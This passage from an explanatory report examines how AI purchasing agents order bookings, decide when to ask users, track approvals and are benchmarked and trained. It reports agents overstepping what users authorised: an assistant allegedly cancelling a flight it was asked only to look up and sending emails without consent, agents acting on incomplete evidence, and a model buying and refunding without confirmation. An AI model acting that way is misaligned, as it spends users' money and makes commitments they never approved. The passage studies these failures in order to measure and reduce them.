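| Claude Opus 5.5 | +636 | 296.5 | 90.7% | 473 |
| Kimi K3 | +155 | 238.5 | 80.7% | 987 |
| GLM 5.2 | −231 | 243.5 | 72.6% | 1,578 |
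| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −573 | 294.5 | 79.1% | 1,324 |

Only GPT 6.1 Sol beat Calendar in both worlds. GPT 6 Luna and MiMo each beat it in one, and the other four lost to it in both. The researchers who designed the simulation also chose Calendar's products and prices, which makes it harder to beat than it may sound. But any of the models could have adopted its most important practice, checking each new booking against the old ones.

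Two worlds are very few, and each model had only one attempt in each. If every model had an even chance of beating Calendar in each world, and the results were independent, at least one of the seven would win in both worlds about 87% of the time:

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac14\right)^7\approx 0.87.$$

A double win is therefore weak evidence by itself. GPT 6.1 Sol's average gain is more convincing because it is more than twice Calendar's, but the ranking of the models in the middle could easily change with more runs.

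The clearest ordering failure was accepting a new booking that took equipment away from an earlier one. After each successful confirmation, Huang and colleagues checked whether any earlier booking that previously had enough equipment was now short. On average, this happened in roughly 2–5% of the relevant confirmations by GPT 6.1 Sol, GPT 6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, and in 14–20% of those by the other four models. The gap appeared in both worlds, so it is probably more reliable than the ranking by profit.

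GPT 6.1 Sol made this mistake too. It had one long-lasting lantern, which a customer had already booked. It looked up that booking, then accepted a second booking with overlapping dates and an earlier pickup. The second customer collected the lantern, and the first booking fell through after GPT 6.1 Sol failed to renegotiate it. The agent could have avoided this without predicting anything, because both bookings were in its records when it accepted the second.

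Agents also knew some rules but applied them inconsistently. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes allowed for cleaning time correctly but repeatedly planned to reuse equipment on the day it was returned. In one case, it worked out that only one of three chairs would be ready for a pickup. It then noticed that it had already confirmed the booking, took this as evidence that same-day reuse must be allowed, and recorded that in its notes for the next day. The chairs came back on time but were still being cleaned when the customer arrived. An agent that relies on its own notes can treat an early commitment as a reason to repeat the same mistake.

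Other checks were correct but too narrow. Claude Opus 5.5 prepared for a shortage of chairs several days away but overlooked the sleeping bags and pads that wouldn't be ready for a booking the next morning. Before accepting or changing a booking, an agent should check every commitment that uses the same equipment, starting with the soonest. A short program could do this, as Calendar's does.

Avoiding conflicts was not enough to make a profit. Claude Opus 5.5 served more bookings than GPT 6.1 Sol but charged too little. Claude charged less for 75 of the 77 bookings that both models served on the same terms, and its total rent was 30–37% lower. It had to turn down later offers because it had already booked the equipment to someone else.

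GPT 6 Luna sometimes made the opposite mistake and protected a booking for too long. It held a sleeping pad back from walk-in customers for twelve days before a pickup, although it could have rented the pad out and had it back with a week to spare. Huang and colleagues tested 40 dates in each run to see whether letting walk-in customers take slightly more of one product would have earned more money without endangering a booking. This was true on 31% of the dates for GPT 6 Luna and 12.5% for GPT 6.1 Sol. Each test covered only one day, so the results don't show how much more either model could have earned over a season.

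When a conflict arose, cancelling early was cheaper. Compensation is 25% of the first day's rent if the agent cancels at least seven days before pickup, and rises steadily to 100% on the day itself. Even the weaker models could handle such a conflict once they noticed it. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that two bookings, one for 13.20 yuan and one for 73.50, needed the same sleeping bag and pad. It cancelled the cheaper booking before pickup, paid 7.86 yuan in compensation, and fulfilled the other.

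## When should an agent ask before committing?

In September 2026, users of the AI assistant Instinct complained that it had made commitments they never asked for. People send Instinct text messages and can connect it to their credit card, email and passwords. One user wrote on X that they had asked it to look up a flight's cancellation terms, and it cancelled the flight. A man in Los Angeles reported a $200 cancellation fee for a restaurant booking he hadn't authorised. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) takes both stories from posts on X and doesn't include the company's side, so they remain allegations. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes earlier complaints that Instinct sent emails without consent.

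If the flight story is accurate, the agent turned a read step into a write step. The user had asked for information, which gave the agent no authority to cancel anything. Some booking sites show the fee only after the customer has started to cancel, so an agent looking for the terms may be one click from cancelling. It should stop before that click and report the fee.

Most requests are less clear-cut, because the user does want the agent to buy something. The agent has to decide whether to ask the user before making a particular purchase.

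### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, acknowledges that waiting for a human can waste a lot of time on a long task. Claude should therefore look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are easy to reverse. But a pause is usually most worth the delay just before a destructive action.

OpenAI puts more weight on what the user agreed to at the start. Under the *Model Spec* (2025), a highly autonomous model needs an agreed scope, which covers acceptable side effects, such as spending, and when the model must stop for approval. If a misunderstanding could cause irreversible harm, the model should lean towards caution. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can add their own rules under what *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls a chain of command.

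OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that it reorganised the guidance around five values, starting with "faithfulness to human intent", because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions "philosophically and practically similar", so the approach to irreversible steps has probably not changed much. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases.

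Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, is stricter. It ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail the task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Such a rule would have helped in Liu and colleagues' test, where five of seven models cancelled a booking without being able to verify the traveller. But the rule could be expensive if an agent has already paid for a hotel room and an approval needed for the rest of the trip doesn't arrive.

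### When a question is worth its cost

Principles like these don't settle whether a $20 cancellation fee deserves a question, but a short calculation can. Asking pays if the expected loss it avoids is greater than the cost of delay and interruption. Let *e* be the chance that the purchase is wrong, *r* the chance that the user notices this when asked, and *L* the loss if the wrong purchase goes through. Let *s* be the chance that a good offer disappears before the user answers, *G* what the user then loses, and *k* the cost of the interruption. The agent should ask if

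$$e\,r\,L > (1-e)\,s\,G+k.$$

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has misunderstood the dates, and the user would notice 80% of the time. Losing the offer would cost the user $100, because the next best one is dearer, and an interruption costs them $2. The answer then depends on the refund terms and on how fast the offer is selling:

| Purchase | Chance of losing the offer while waiting | Expected loss avoided | Cost of delay and interruption | Ask? |
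|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| $300 non-refundable flight | 1% | $12.00 | $2.95 | Yes |
| $300 non-refundable flight, selling fast | 20% | $12.00 | $21.00 | No |
| Room with a $20 cancellation fee | 1% | $0.80 | $2.95 | No |

Asking about the first flight is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above about 1.2%. For the flight that is selling fast, the agent would have done better to ask an hour earlier, when waiting for an answer would have done little harm. The agent can book the room without asking only if somebody will notice a mistake before the cancellation deadline.

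The test applies only to purchases that the user has already authorised in general terms. If a fare is above the user's limit, the agent has to ask the user or not buy it, whatever the result of the calculation.

### Three ways to ask

For a bundle, the agent can ask before every purchase, ask once about the whole plan, or act on conditions the user set in advance. Suppose all three parts of a trip are available at the start, and the agent buys the ticket, then the room, then the flight. Each time it waits for an answer, each unbought part has a 5% chance of selling out. After each answer, the agent checks availability again and stops if any of those parts has sold out.

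| Way of asking | Questions while buying | Chance of a complete trip | Expected stranded cost | Expected net value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before every purchase | 3 | 74% | $30 | $227 |
| Once, before the first purchase | 1 | 86% | $0 | $300 |
| Conditions set in advance | 0 | 100% | $0 | $350 |

Asking before every purchase is the only method here that leaves the user having paid for something they can't use, even though it sounds like the most careful one. The agent asks its second and third questions after the user has already paid for something, and the flight has to stay available while the agent waits for all three answers.

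These figures leave out the mistakes that the user would catch if asked. Suppose a misunderstanding would make the whole $650 trip worthless, and the user would again notice it 80% of the time. Asking once is then better than acting on conditions set in advance if such a mistake is more than about 8.5% likely. If each part has only a 1% chance of selling out during the wait, the threshold falls to about 2%. A single question is therefore a good default for an unfamiliar trip. Advance conditions suit a trip that the user has taken many times or one that is selling quickly.

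The best time for the agent to ask its single question is after the look-ups and before the first irreversible step. The user needs to see the total price, which parts are final, and the worst case, which for this trip is losing $350 if the flight sells out after everything else is booked. The agent should ask the user to approve fallbacks at the same time, such as a second hotel at up to $220 or a later flight at up to $400. Otherwise, if a room sells out, it will have to ask again after paying for the ticket.

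Asking for approval after the first purchases can waste them if the user answers too late. Suppose the agent has bought the ticket and the room, has the flight on a ten-minute hold, and asks the user, who is in a meeting, to approve the fare. If there is a 30% chance that the user answers after the hold expires, and a 50% chance that the seat is gone by then, the trip fails 15% of the time. Failure would lose the trip's $350 gain and the $350 already spent, so asking has an expected cost of $105. The same risk of a late answer before the first purchase would have had half the expected cost, because only the $350 gain would have been at stake.

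When the agent can't avoid asking a question close to a deadline, it helps to have agreed with the user on what to do if they don't reply. For example, the user might say at the start that the agent should buy the flight if it costs less than $400 and they haven't replied by two minutes before the hold ends.

Not everyone will want to give that kind of permission. Realtid's *AI ska boka om ditt flyg* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that most travellers are happy for AI to find a cheap ticket but want to make the decision themselves when it is time to pay. Europeans were considerably more sceptical than people elsewhere. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), 52% of consumers want to choose how they pay when an agent reaches the checkout with a $300 purchase. That figure covers only the payment method, not how many would insist on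 approving the purchase itself.

### When people stop reading the questions

A confirmation protects the user only if they read it. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million browser security warnings. They clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings in either Chrome or Firefox. So people don't ignore every warning, and their response may depend on both how a warning looks and how often it is a false alarm.

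Users of AI agents also tend to stop approving each step as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, newer users of its coding tool let it work without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that many had switched from approving steps to watching the work. Watching can be a sensible way to supervise coding, where most steps are easy to undo, but it works badly for buying a non-refundable flight, because the purchase is final before anyone can interrupt.

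In the test above, fatigue lowers *r*. If the agent asks so many questions that the user notices a wrong date only 20% of the time instead of 80%, asking about the $300 flight avoids an expected loss of $3 instead of $12. That barely covers the $2.95 it costs to ask. Every unnecessary question about a refundable room therefore makes the question about the flight less useful.

### Approvals that go out of date

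A purchase can also change after the user approves it. The fare might rise from $80 to $120 before the agent pays, or the user might approve flights for two passengers and then change the date for one. If the agent relies on the old approval, it buys something the user didn't agree to, but if it starts over, it asks again about details that haven't changed.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tracks which approvals depend on which facts. It stores what the user has authorised, what a reliable source such as the airline has reported, and what follows from the two, and it gives each item a version number. When an item changes, the software invalidates only the items that depend on it. If passenger B's date changes, for example, B's flight and price need checking again, but everything about passenger A remains valid.

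Before each write step, the software checks the items that this step depends on and does one of three things:

- It *authorises* the step if every approval and fact is present and current.
- It *blocks* the step if it breaks a business rule that the user has no power to waive.
- Otherwise it asks for a *minimal repair*, the smallest set of missing facts and approvals. With a $100 limit and a $120 fare, it shows the user the $20 excess and asks whether to raise the limit for that booking.

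Some consequences need separate approval. If a customer pays a $348 fare with a non-refundable $500 certificate, they lose the remaining $152. They may not have realised this when they agreed to the flight and the payment method, so the software asks them about the loss separately. It also repeats its check just before the step goes through, in case the price has changed since the customer answered.

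Wang and colleagues tested the method on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench. They called a task unsafe if the agent took at least one write step that broke the rules or lacked authorisation, and compared the results with those of an agent that had only the written policy:

| Model | Unsafe airline tasks (of 50) | Airline tasks completed safely | Unsafe shop tasks (of 114) | Shop tasks completed safely |
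|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8 → 0 | 60% → 80% | 3 → 1 | 86.8% → 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 → 4 | 50% → 64% | 15 → 1 | 59.6% → 69.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 23 → 2 | 50% → 72% | 8 → 0 | 78.1% → 82.5% |

The total number of unsafe tasks fell from 75 to 8, and the agents usually completed more tasks safely. Two AI reviewers judged the safety of the steps, and a human settled their disagreements.

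It is less clear how much of the gain comes from invalidating only the affected approvals. A version that discarded every approval after a change and asked for them all again had 18 unsafe airline tasks across the three models, compared with 6 for the full method. That is odd, because asking again should be at least as safe. Longer conversations may have confused the models, or some of the difference may be chance.

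A separate test shows the benefit more directly. Wang and colleagues took write steps from earlier runs, changed the permissions or the facts, and limited how many requests the user would answer. With four answers allowed, the results were:

| Method | Cases handled correctly and safely | Cases with an unsafe step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reuse the old approval | 25.0% | 702 |
| Start again from scratch | 25.0% | 0 |
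| Keep unaffected approvals, ask for everything missing | 69.4% | 0 |
| Keep unaffected approvals, ask for the minimum | 91.7% | 0 |

Starting from scratch was safe only because the agent never got enough answers to act. Even with 16 answers, the agent starting from scratch handled only 75% of the cases, while the full method handled all of them with eight. The researchers designed these cases around the kinds of change their method handles, so the percentages don't measure how often such changes happen to real customers. The method also requires a developer to correctly specify what each tool does and which approvals it needs.

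When an agent is buying a bundle, the fare may pass the user's limit after the agent has bought the ticket and the room. The software then pauses the purchase and asks the user, and the hold may run out before the user answers. The user can prevent this by setting two limits for the flight at the start, such as $350 before the agent has bought anything and $600 once it has paid for the other parts. The second limit can be higher because failing to book the flight would then waste the $350 spent on the ticket and room.

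### A signed record of what the user allowed

Sellers and banks also need to know what the user allowed. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give them a record they can check. It uses mandates, digital documents with a cryptographic signature that lets anyone detect later changes.

The first version had three kinds of mandate. If the user is present, the seller signs a cart with the exact items and price, and the agent asks the user to sign it too. The user's signature creates a *cart mandate*. If the user will be away, they set conditions in advance by signing an *intent mandate*, which describes what the agent may buy. It can limit the agent to named sellers or refundable items, set an expiry time, and require the user to confirm the final cart. A *payment mandate* then shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part and whether the user was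 present.

In an example from Google's AP2 announcement, a user asks for a return flight and a hotel in Palm Springs for a total of $700. The agent looks for a combination that fits, then signs both bookings at the same time. AP2 can therefore record a user's authorization to book a flight and a hotel within one budget.

But signing both bookings together doesn't guarantee that both succeed, because the airline and the hotel each process their own payment. The agent or the user's payment software also has to track total spending against the shared budget. If the flight costs $400, the hotel's cart doesn't show that only $300 is left.

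### Who pays for a mistake

Mandates can help establish who made an error. If the user signed a cart with the wrong date, the mistake was at least partly theirs. If the agent bought something outside the signed conditions, the record indicates that the agent made the mistake. But the protocol only supplies evidence, and the law and the card companies' rules decide who pays.

Users often have weak legal grounds for undoing an agent's mistake. In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but the limit doesn't cover use by someone the cardholder has authorised. A person who gave an agent their card may therefore struggle to argue that a wrong booking was unauthorised.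 According to Direct Message News, the question is unsettled because the rules for reversing card payments are designed for fraud by humans, and the law on acting for others is designed for agents that are people or companies.

Manatt's *AI Gone Wild* recounts the best-known legal case, in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a refund policy its chatbot had invented, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A customer might use similar reasoning against the company behind a shopping agent. But Air Canada had given its own customer false information, whereas a seller that receives a mistaken order from someone else's agent has usually done nothing wrong.

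Payment companies differ in how they handle purchases by agents. American Express has pledged to cover the cost if agents make mistakes, according to Kubinec (2026), in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with card details that customers have given them. Whether a user has to pay for a wrong booking could therefore depend on the payment company, and an agent that can't tell who will pay should assume that the user will. Even a full refund of a $300 flight wouldn't replace the ticket and hotel room that the user can no longer use.

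## How can good ordering be measured and trained?

In the three-part trip, an agent that buys the flight first and the event ticket last gets the same pass-or-fail score as an agent that buys in the best order. Both complete the trip in 43.2% of runs, but the expected values of their plans differ by $142.80.

Recording the money each run gains or loses would show the difference between orders, but only after many runs, because luck affects the result far more than the order does. Even with the best order, one run can gain $350 and the next lose $350. The second-best order, which starts with the hotel room, averages $24 less per run. A developer would need about 760 runs with each order before that gap was twice its standard error.

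### A test based on regret

A developer who builds the market can do better, because the simulator then contains the true odds. The following design is a proposal, not an existing benchmark:

1. The developer sets every price, refund term and chance of selling out, and states what the trip is worth to the user.
2. A planning program works backwards from the end of the task to find the best plan and the value of each alternative.
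3. The agent attempts the task with ordinary search, booking and cancellation tools.
4. A program calculates the agent's regret and splits it by cause.

Let *C* be a plan's chance of completing the trip, *V* the trip's value and *B* the basic price of all its parts. Let *S* be the expected stranded cost, *F* the expected spending on flexibility, such as hold fees and surcharges for refundable rates, and *Q* the expected cost of interrupting the user with questions. The plan is then worth *C*(*V* − *B*) − *S* − *F* − *Q*. With stars marking the best plan, regret is

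$$(C^*-C)(V-B)+(S-S^*)+(F-F^*)+(Q-Q^*).$$

The four terms measure missed completions, money spent on steps that end up being useless, overpaying for flexibility, and unnecessary questions. The table applies them to five agents. It assumes that a refundable room costs $80 extra and that each question costs the user $2. The user's instructions are clear, so asking questions can't help the agent catch any mistakes.

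| Agent | Missed completions | Stranded cost | Flexibility | Questions | Regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Buys in the best order | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Same, but asks before every purchase | $0 | $0 | $0 | $4.16 | $4.16 |
| Pays for the refundable room and books it first | $0 | −$23.84 | $34.56 | $0 | $10.72 |
| Never buys anything | $151.20 | −$40.80 | $0 | $0 | $110.40 |
| Buys flight, hotel, ticket | $0 | $142.80 | $0 | $0 | $142.80 |

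A negative entry is a saving that offsets part of another loss. For example, the refundable room reduces the stranded cost, but by less than the surcharge.

The agent that never buys has no stranded cost, so a test that counted only that would rank it first. Counting missed completions corrects this, and they matter more as the trip becomes more valuable. If the trip were worth $2,000, never buying would have a regret of $542.40, while the worst order's regret would still be $142.80. The test also needs trips that aren't worth starting. If the trip were worth $700, even the best order would lose $19.20 on average, so the agent should buy nothing. AgentAbstain's paired tasks guard against fixed habits in a similar way.

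The developer can also locate the mistake. Let *W*(*s*) be the value of the best plan from state *s*, and *W*(*s*, *a*) the value of taking action *a* and then following the best plan. An agent's regret equals the expected sum of its losses at each decision:

$$\text{regret}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(W(s_t)-W(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The agent that buys the flight, then the room, then the ticket loses $121.20 by choosing the flight first. If it gets the flight, which happens 90% of the time, it loses another $24 by choosing the room before the ticket. Its total expected regret is 121.20 + 0.9 × 24 = $142.80. About 85% of that comes from the first purchase, and a single run is enough to reveal that mistake.

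These calculations evaluate the agent based on what it knew when it acted. A buyer who knew in advance which parts were available would gain $151.20 on average. Compared with that buyer, an agent that made no mistakes would still fall $40.80 short because of bad luck. The planning program should therefore be given the probabilities, but not the outcomes.

The agent needs the same information that was used to work out the best plan. If the developer states the odds, the test measures ordering alone. If the developer supplies old booking records instead, the test also measures how well the agent estimates the odds. The agent should still be marked down for missing something that a free look-up would have revealed, because the best plan includes that look-up.

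Prices and odds should vary enough that no fixed habit, such as buying the cheapest part first, does well everywhere. A short program that follows the bundle rule would be a useful baseline, as Calendar is in OutfitterBench. The design's main weakness is that someone has to invent the odds. Low regret in the simulator would show that an agent can put purchases in a good order when it has good information, but not that it can get such information from real booking sites.

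### Checking the evidence before each action

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeActBench, a benchmark in which software checks whether the agent had the necessary facts and earlier results before each action. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge. The agent must first establish that the charge is a duplicate, that it is still refundable and how much it was. Reading the amount of another charge doesn't count, even if the two amounts match. If the agent must then notify the customer, it has to use the reference number that the refund returned.

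The software keeps a ledger of where each fact came from. If *R*(*a*) is the set of facts that action *a* requires, then

$$\text{Supported}(a)\iff \text{every } r\in R(a) \text{ was established before } a.$$

An agent that guesses correctly therefore fails.

SafeActBench has 656 cases. In 86 of them, the model only judges whether a proposed action should go ahead. In the other 570, it has to use tools, and the right result may be no action, one action or several linked actions. Lin and colleagues ran each model in two harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. These are the results in the harness associated with each model's developer:

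| Model | Judging a proposed action | Investigating, then not acting | One action | Chain of actions | Branching actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 63.4% | 60.3% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5% | 65.7% | 52.7% | 58.3% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5% | 49.1% | 61.1% | 65.2% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9% | 72.6% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 53.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7% | 34.3% | 32.1% | 12.1% | 34.1% |

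Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score, 67.2%. All five models were far better at judging an action than at gathering the evidence for it. In single-action runs where the agent acted, it did so before the evidence was complete 37–67% of the time, depending on the model and harness. Once agents had the evidence, they acted correctly 93–100% of the time in nine of the ten set-ups.

In only 1.2% of AgentAbstain runs, by contrast, agents acted before a planted problem became visible. SafeActBench counts every missing fact, including those that would have revealed no problem, so its higher figure suggests that agents often skip checks, usually without causing harm.

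Lin and colleagues also made one decisive record unavailable in 43 single-action cases and reran three of the models. The agents still acted in about half of the runs they completed. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the tool that should have returned the record. Warning them that missing evidence doesn't imply safety made no clear difference. Oddly, they acted much less often, in 6–10 of 43 cases, when the requester claimed to have already checked the record.

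This check is necessary but not enough for a bundle. SafeActBench accepts independent actions in any order, so an agent would pass whether it bought the flight or the ticket first. It also weights every required fact equally, so an agent fails for skipping a check even if the check would cost more than the mistake it might prevent. A regret score would account for both the order of the actions and the relative costs of checks and mistakes.

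### When the score itself is wrong

A test with unclear rules can mark a sensible sequence of steps as a failure. In τ²-bench, the airline doesn't let customers change the flights on a basic-economy ticket, but it does let them upgrade the cabin, and customers in higher cabins can change flights. The policy doesn't specify whether a customer may upgrade and then change the flight, or whether an agent may get round the ban by cancelling and rebooking. Some agents use these sequences and others refuse, but the answer key accepts only one response.

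Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that ambiguities like these affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks. Three models passed 37% of their attempts at those tasks and 51% of their attempts at the rest. GPT-5 was the best of the three on the unaffected tasks but lost the most on the others:

| Model | Unaffected tasks | Affected tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 64.5% | 32.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48.3% | 42.9% |
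| Mistral-Large-3 | 40.7% | 35.7% |

Cao argues that if the affected tasks were just harder, the strongest model should have had the smallest penalty. The argument is plausible, but each model made only 28 attempts at the affected tasks, so the size of the penalty is uncertain. A later version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, corrected the tasks one by one but left the policy unchanged. Two of the tasks depend on the same policy clause, yet the benchmark now allows an agent to upgrade and then change the flight in one task and forbids it in the other.

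The shop's policy also had two ambiguities, but neither affected any scores. The shop's tools reject further changes to an order once it has been changed, so agents can't act on the disputed reading. The proposed simulator could enforce its own rules in the same way, provided that the written instructions match the program.

Tests can also pass runs that should fail. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used GPT-5 to check three models' τ-bench transcripts for violations, such as breaking a policy or telling the customer something false. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained at least one. Rejecting those runs lowered the share of tasks that a model passed in all four attempts to between 2% and 24%, and changed the ranking of the models. Many of the violations were false statements rather than misplaced steps, so these figures don't measure bad ordering.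 GPT-5 was also one of the three models being judged.

### Training on justified decisions

Scoring errors matter more once developers train on the scores. The simplest training method is to have a model imitate successful runs. For the trip, this would teach the model nothing about order. 43.2% of the runs that follow the worst order succeed, and each would enter the training data as an example to copy.

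Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory2Gym*, tackle a related flaw, which is that a successful run can contain steps the agent had no good reason to take. Their method has four steps:

1. *Find the gaps.* Software describes each run as a path, such as look-up, error, clarification, second look-up, confirmation and cancellation. It then counts how often each path occurs. In one pool of 34,772 runs, 40.9% had at most two decisions worth training on, and only 10% had such a decision after a real error.
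2. *Fill them.* A generator writes a request and a starting database that call for a rare path, and a teacher model carries out the task in a working environment.
3. *Select decisions.* The software marks the individual decisions that a student model should imitate.
4. *Balance the examples.* It selects runs so that rare paths appear often enough, and gives each conversation equal weight so that long ones don't dominate.

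The rule for selecting decision *t* is

$$m_t = R\cdot \mathbf{1}[q\preceq A]\cdot e_t\cdot v_t.$$

Each factor is 0 or 1. *R* is 1 if the whole run succeeded. The bracket is 1 if the run's valid actions *A* include the required steps *q* in the required order, possibly with other steps in between. *e*ₜ is 1 if the step worked, and *v*ₜ is 1 if the agent could already see the tool and any identifier it used, such as an order number. The student imitates only decisions for which all four are 1. A failed look-up stays in the conversation so the student can learn how to recover from it without learning to repeat it.

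Hu and colleagues give an example of the shop's once-only trap. A customer wanted to change the address and items on an order. MUA-RL-8B, an agent from another group, had the right address but changed the laptop first, so the shop rejected the new address. The agent then tried to cancel the order, but the shop rejected that too. It also changed the address in the customer's profile, which didn't affect the order. A model trained with Trajectory2Gym changed the address first and then the items.

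In another case, the agent LoopTool-8B submitted a return before the customer had confirmed it. The customer then asked for an exchange, which the shop no longer allowed. Hu and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

The method improved five Qwen3 models of different sizes by an average of 16.9–29.8 percentage points across τ-bench, τ²-bench and the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of whether models call tools correctly. But the scores cover tool use in general, with no separate result for ordering, and the τ-bench airline tasks had appeared in training. Hu and colleagues also tested parts of the method on the 8-billion-parameter model, with one run per version. Training only on justified decisions added 2.75 points to the average, while giving each conversation equal weight, which is unrelated to ordering, added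 8 points.

The selection rule covers only orders that a task requires. The trip allows all six orders, so a successful run that bought the flight first would still qualify. Developers could fix this by adding a factor that is 1 only if the decision's regret in a simulator is close to zero. This would remove the flight-first purchase from the training data even when the trip succeeded.

### Practice tasks with traps

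An agent can't learn to avoid dead ends from tasks that don't have any. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu et al., 2026) points out that developers often start from a working sequence of tool calls and write a request to match it, so rules rarely block the agent in the resulting data.

LOGIGEN uses three AI agents to generate tasks. The first writes the policy of an imaginary business, deliberately including irreversible changes of state, and turns its rules into database checks that reject forbidden steps. The second sets up a starting state close to a limit. For example, a customer limited to *N* bookings might already have *N* − 1. The third explores by trial and error until it finds a sequence that works, and the resulting database state becomes the target. The system produced over 20,000 tasks in eight fields, including travel. In a corporate travel example, flights over $1,000 need a manager's approval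 before the agent can issue the ticket.

Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) built GRADUS, which generates tasks for a business that already exists. A language model first describes every action *a* as a list of conditions and consequences,

$$g(a)=\{r_{a,1}\Rightarrow q_{a,1},\ r_{a,2}\Rightarrow q_{a,2},\ \ldots\},$$

so a cancellation might lead to a refund under one condition and a refusal under another. GRADUS then links actions so that one changes the conditions for the next. For example, a customer changes a booking and then wants to cancel it, and the change affects whether they can. It can also add unrelated requests or repeat an action across several bookings. With each round of additions, the tasks became harder, and an untrained model's success rate fell from 87% to 17%.

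Difficult tasks often fail their first quality check because the task or its model answer contains an error. Many systems discard these tasks, which leaves mostly easy ones. GRADUS identifies whether the task or the answer is wrong and repairs it. Medium-hard and hard tasks together made up 41% of the tasks accepted at first, 75% of those recovered in the next round, and 83% of those recovered in the round after that.

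Models trained with each of the three systems improved greatly on τ²-bench:

| Training system | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Trajectory2Gym | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28% | 84% |
| LOGIGEN | Qwen3-32B | 41% | 80% |
| GRADUS | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59% | 89% |

Readers can't use the table to rank the systems, because the starting scores are so different. The groups probably used different model versions and test settings.

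It is also unclear how much the linked tasks helped. When Ping and colleagues left out the stage that links and extends tasks, success on a car assistant's ambiguous requests fell from 60% to 55%, a drop about as large as the variation between runs. Removing the lists of conditions and consequences lowered success to 45%.

Higher average scores don't make an agent dependable, either. A 32-billion-parameter LOGIGEN model passed 81.6% of shop tasks on a single attempt, but only 56.1% four times out of four. Someone who lets an agent spend money needs the reliability that the lower figure measures.

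GRADUS can also produce harder tests. Ping and colleagues kept tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved in at most five of eight attempts, and two people checked them. GPT-5.2, which was not used in the selection, scored 64% on the new airline tasks, compared with 82% on the original ones, and 62% on the new shop tasks, compared with 88%. Both models are now old, but developers can repeat the procedure with newer ones.

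### Rewards for getting closer

LOGIGEN also uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. To reward progress before the end of a task, Zeng and colleagues count how many database records differ from the target and calculate

$$P_t = 1-\frac{\text{differences remaining at step } t}{\text{differences at the start}}.$$

In their tasks, a known sequence always reaches the target, so getting closer usually means real progress. The same score would be misleading for an all-or-nothing bundle with uncertain availability. If each booking adds one record, every purchase raises *P* by a third. An agent that buys the flight and the room and then finds the event sold out scores 0.67 and wastes $450, while one that tries the ticket first and stops when it is sold out scores 0 and wastes nothing. On average, the worst order ends with a score of 0.68 and the best with 0.50,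 so a developer who rewarded closeness to the target would train the agent to buy the flight first.

For individual steps, Zeng and colleagues' method keeps only the penalties for moving away from the target and drops the bonuses for getting closer, so it doesn't reward half-finished trips. But it would also penalise an agent for sensibly cancelling a refundable room after the event sells out, because the cancellation moves the database away from the target. Rewards based on the regret of each decision would avoid this problem, because the best plan after a sell-out may include cancelling.

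### Teaching models what their tools do

Another approach is to teach a model what its tools can change. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built EffectWorld, a simulated office in which every tool has one of four labels. The labels are *read*; *pure*, for tools that only calculate; *write*, for tools whose changes the agent can correct later; and *destructive*, for tools that do something the agent can't take back, such as sending an email.

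The labels let a program check each run without a human or AI judge. A run is safe if the user confirmed every destructive step, the agent read the current state before changing it, and the agent didn't repeat a step such as sending an email or creating an event. Kovalenko and Redchych then trained small models on correct runs. On new tasks with familiar tools, the success rate of Qwen3-4B rose from 53% to 99%. The model took 94 destructive steps without confirmation in 498 tasks before training, and none after its first round of training.

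The caution didn't carry over to an online shop with tools the model had never seen. It completed more tasks, but it also bought, cancelled and refunded more often without asking:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Shop tasks completed (of 547) | Destructive steps without confirmation |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 74.4% | 7 |
| Correct runs | 82.6% | 24 |
| Correct runs, with the labels shown to the model | 83.9% | 19 |
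| Correct runs, plus declining when the needed tool is missing | 77.9% | 42 |
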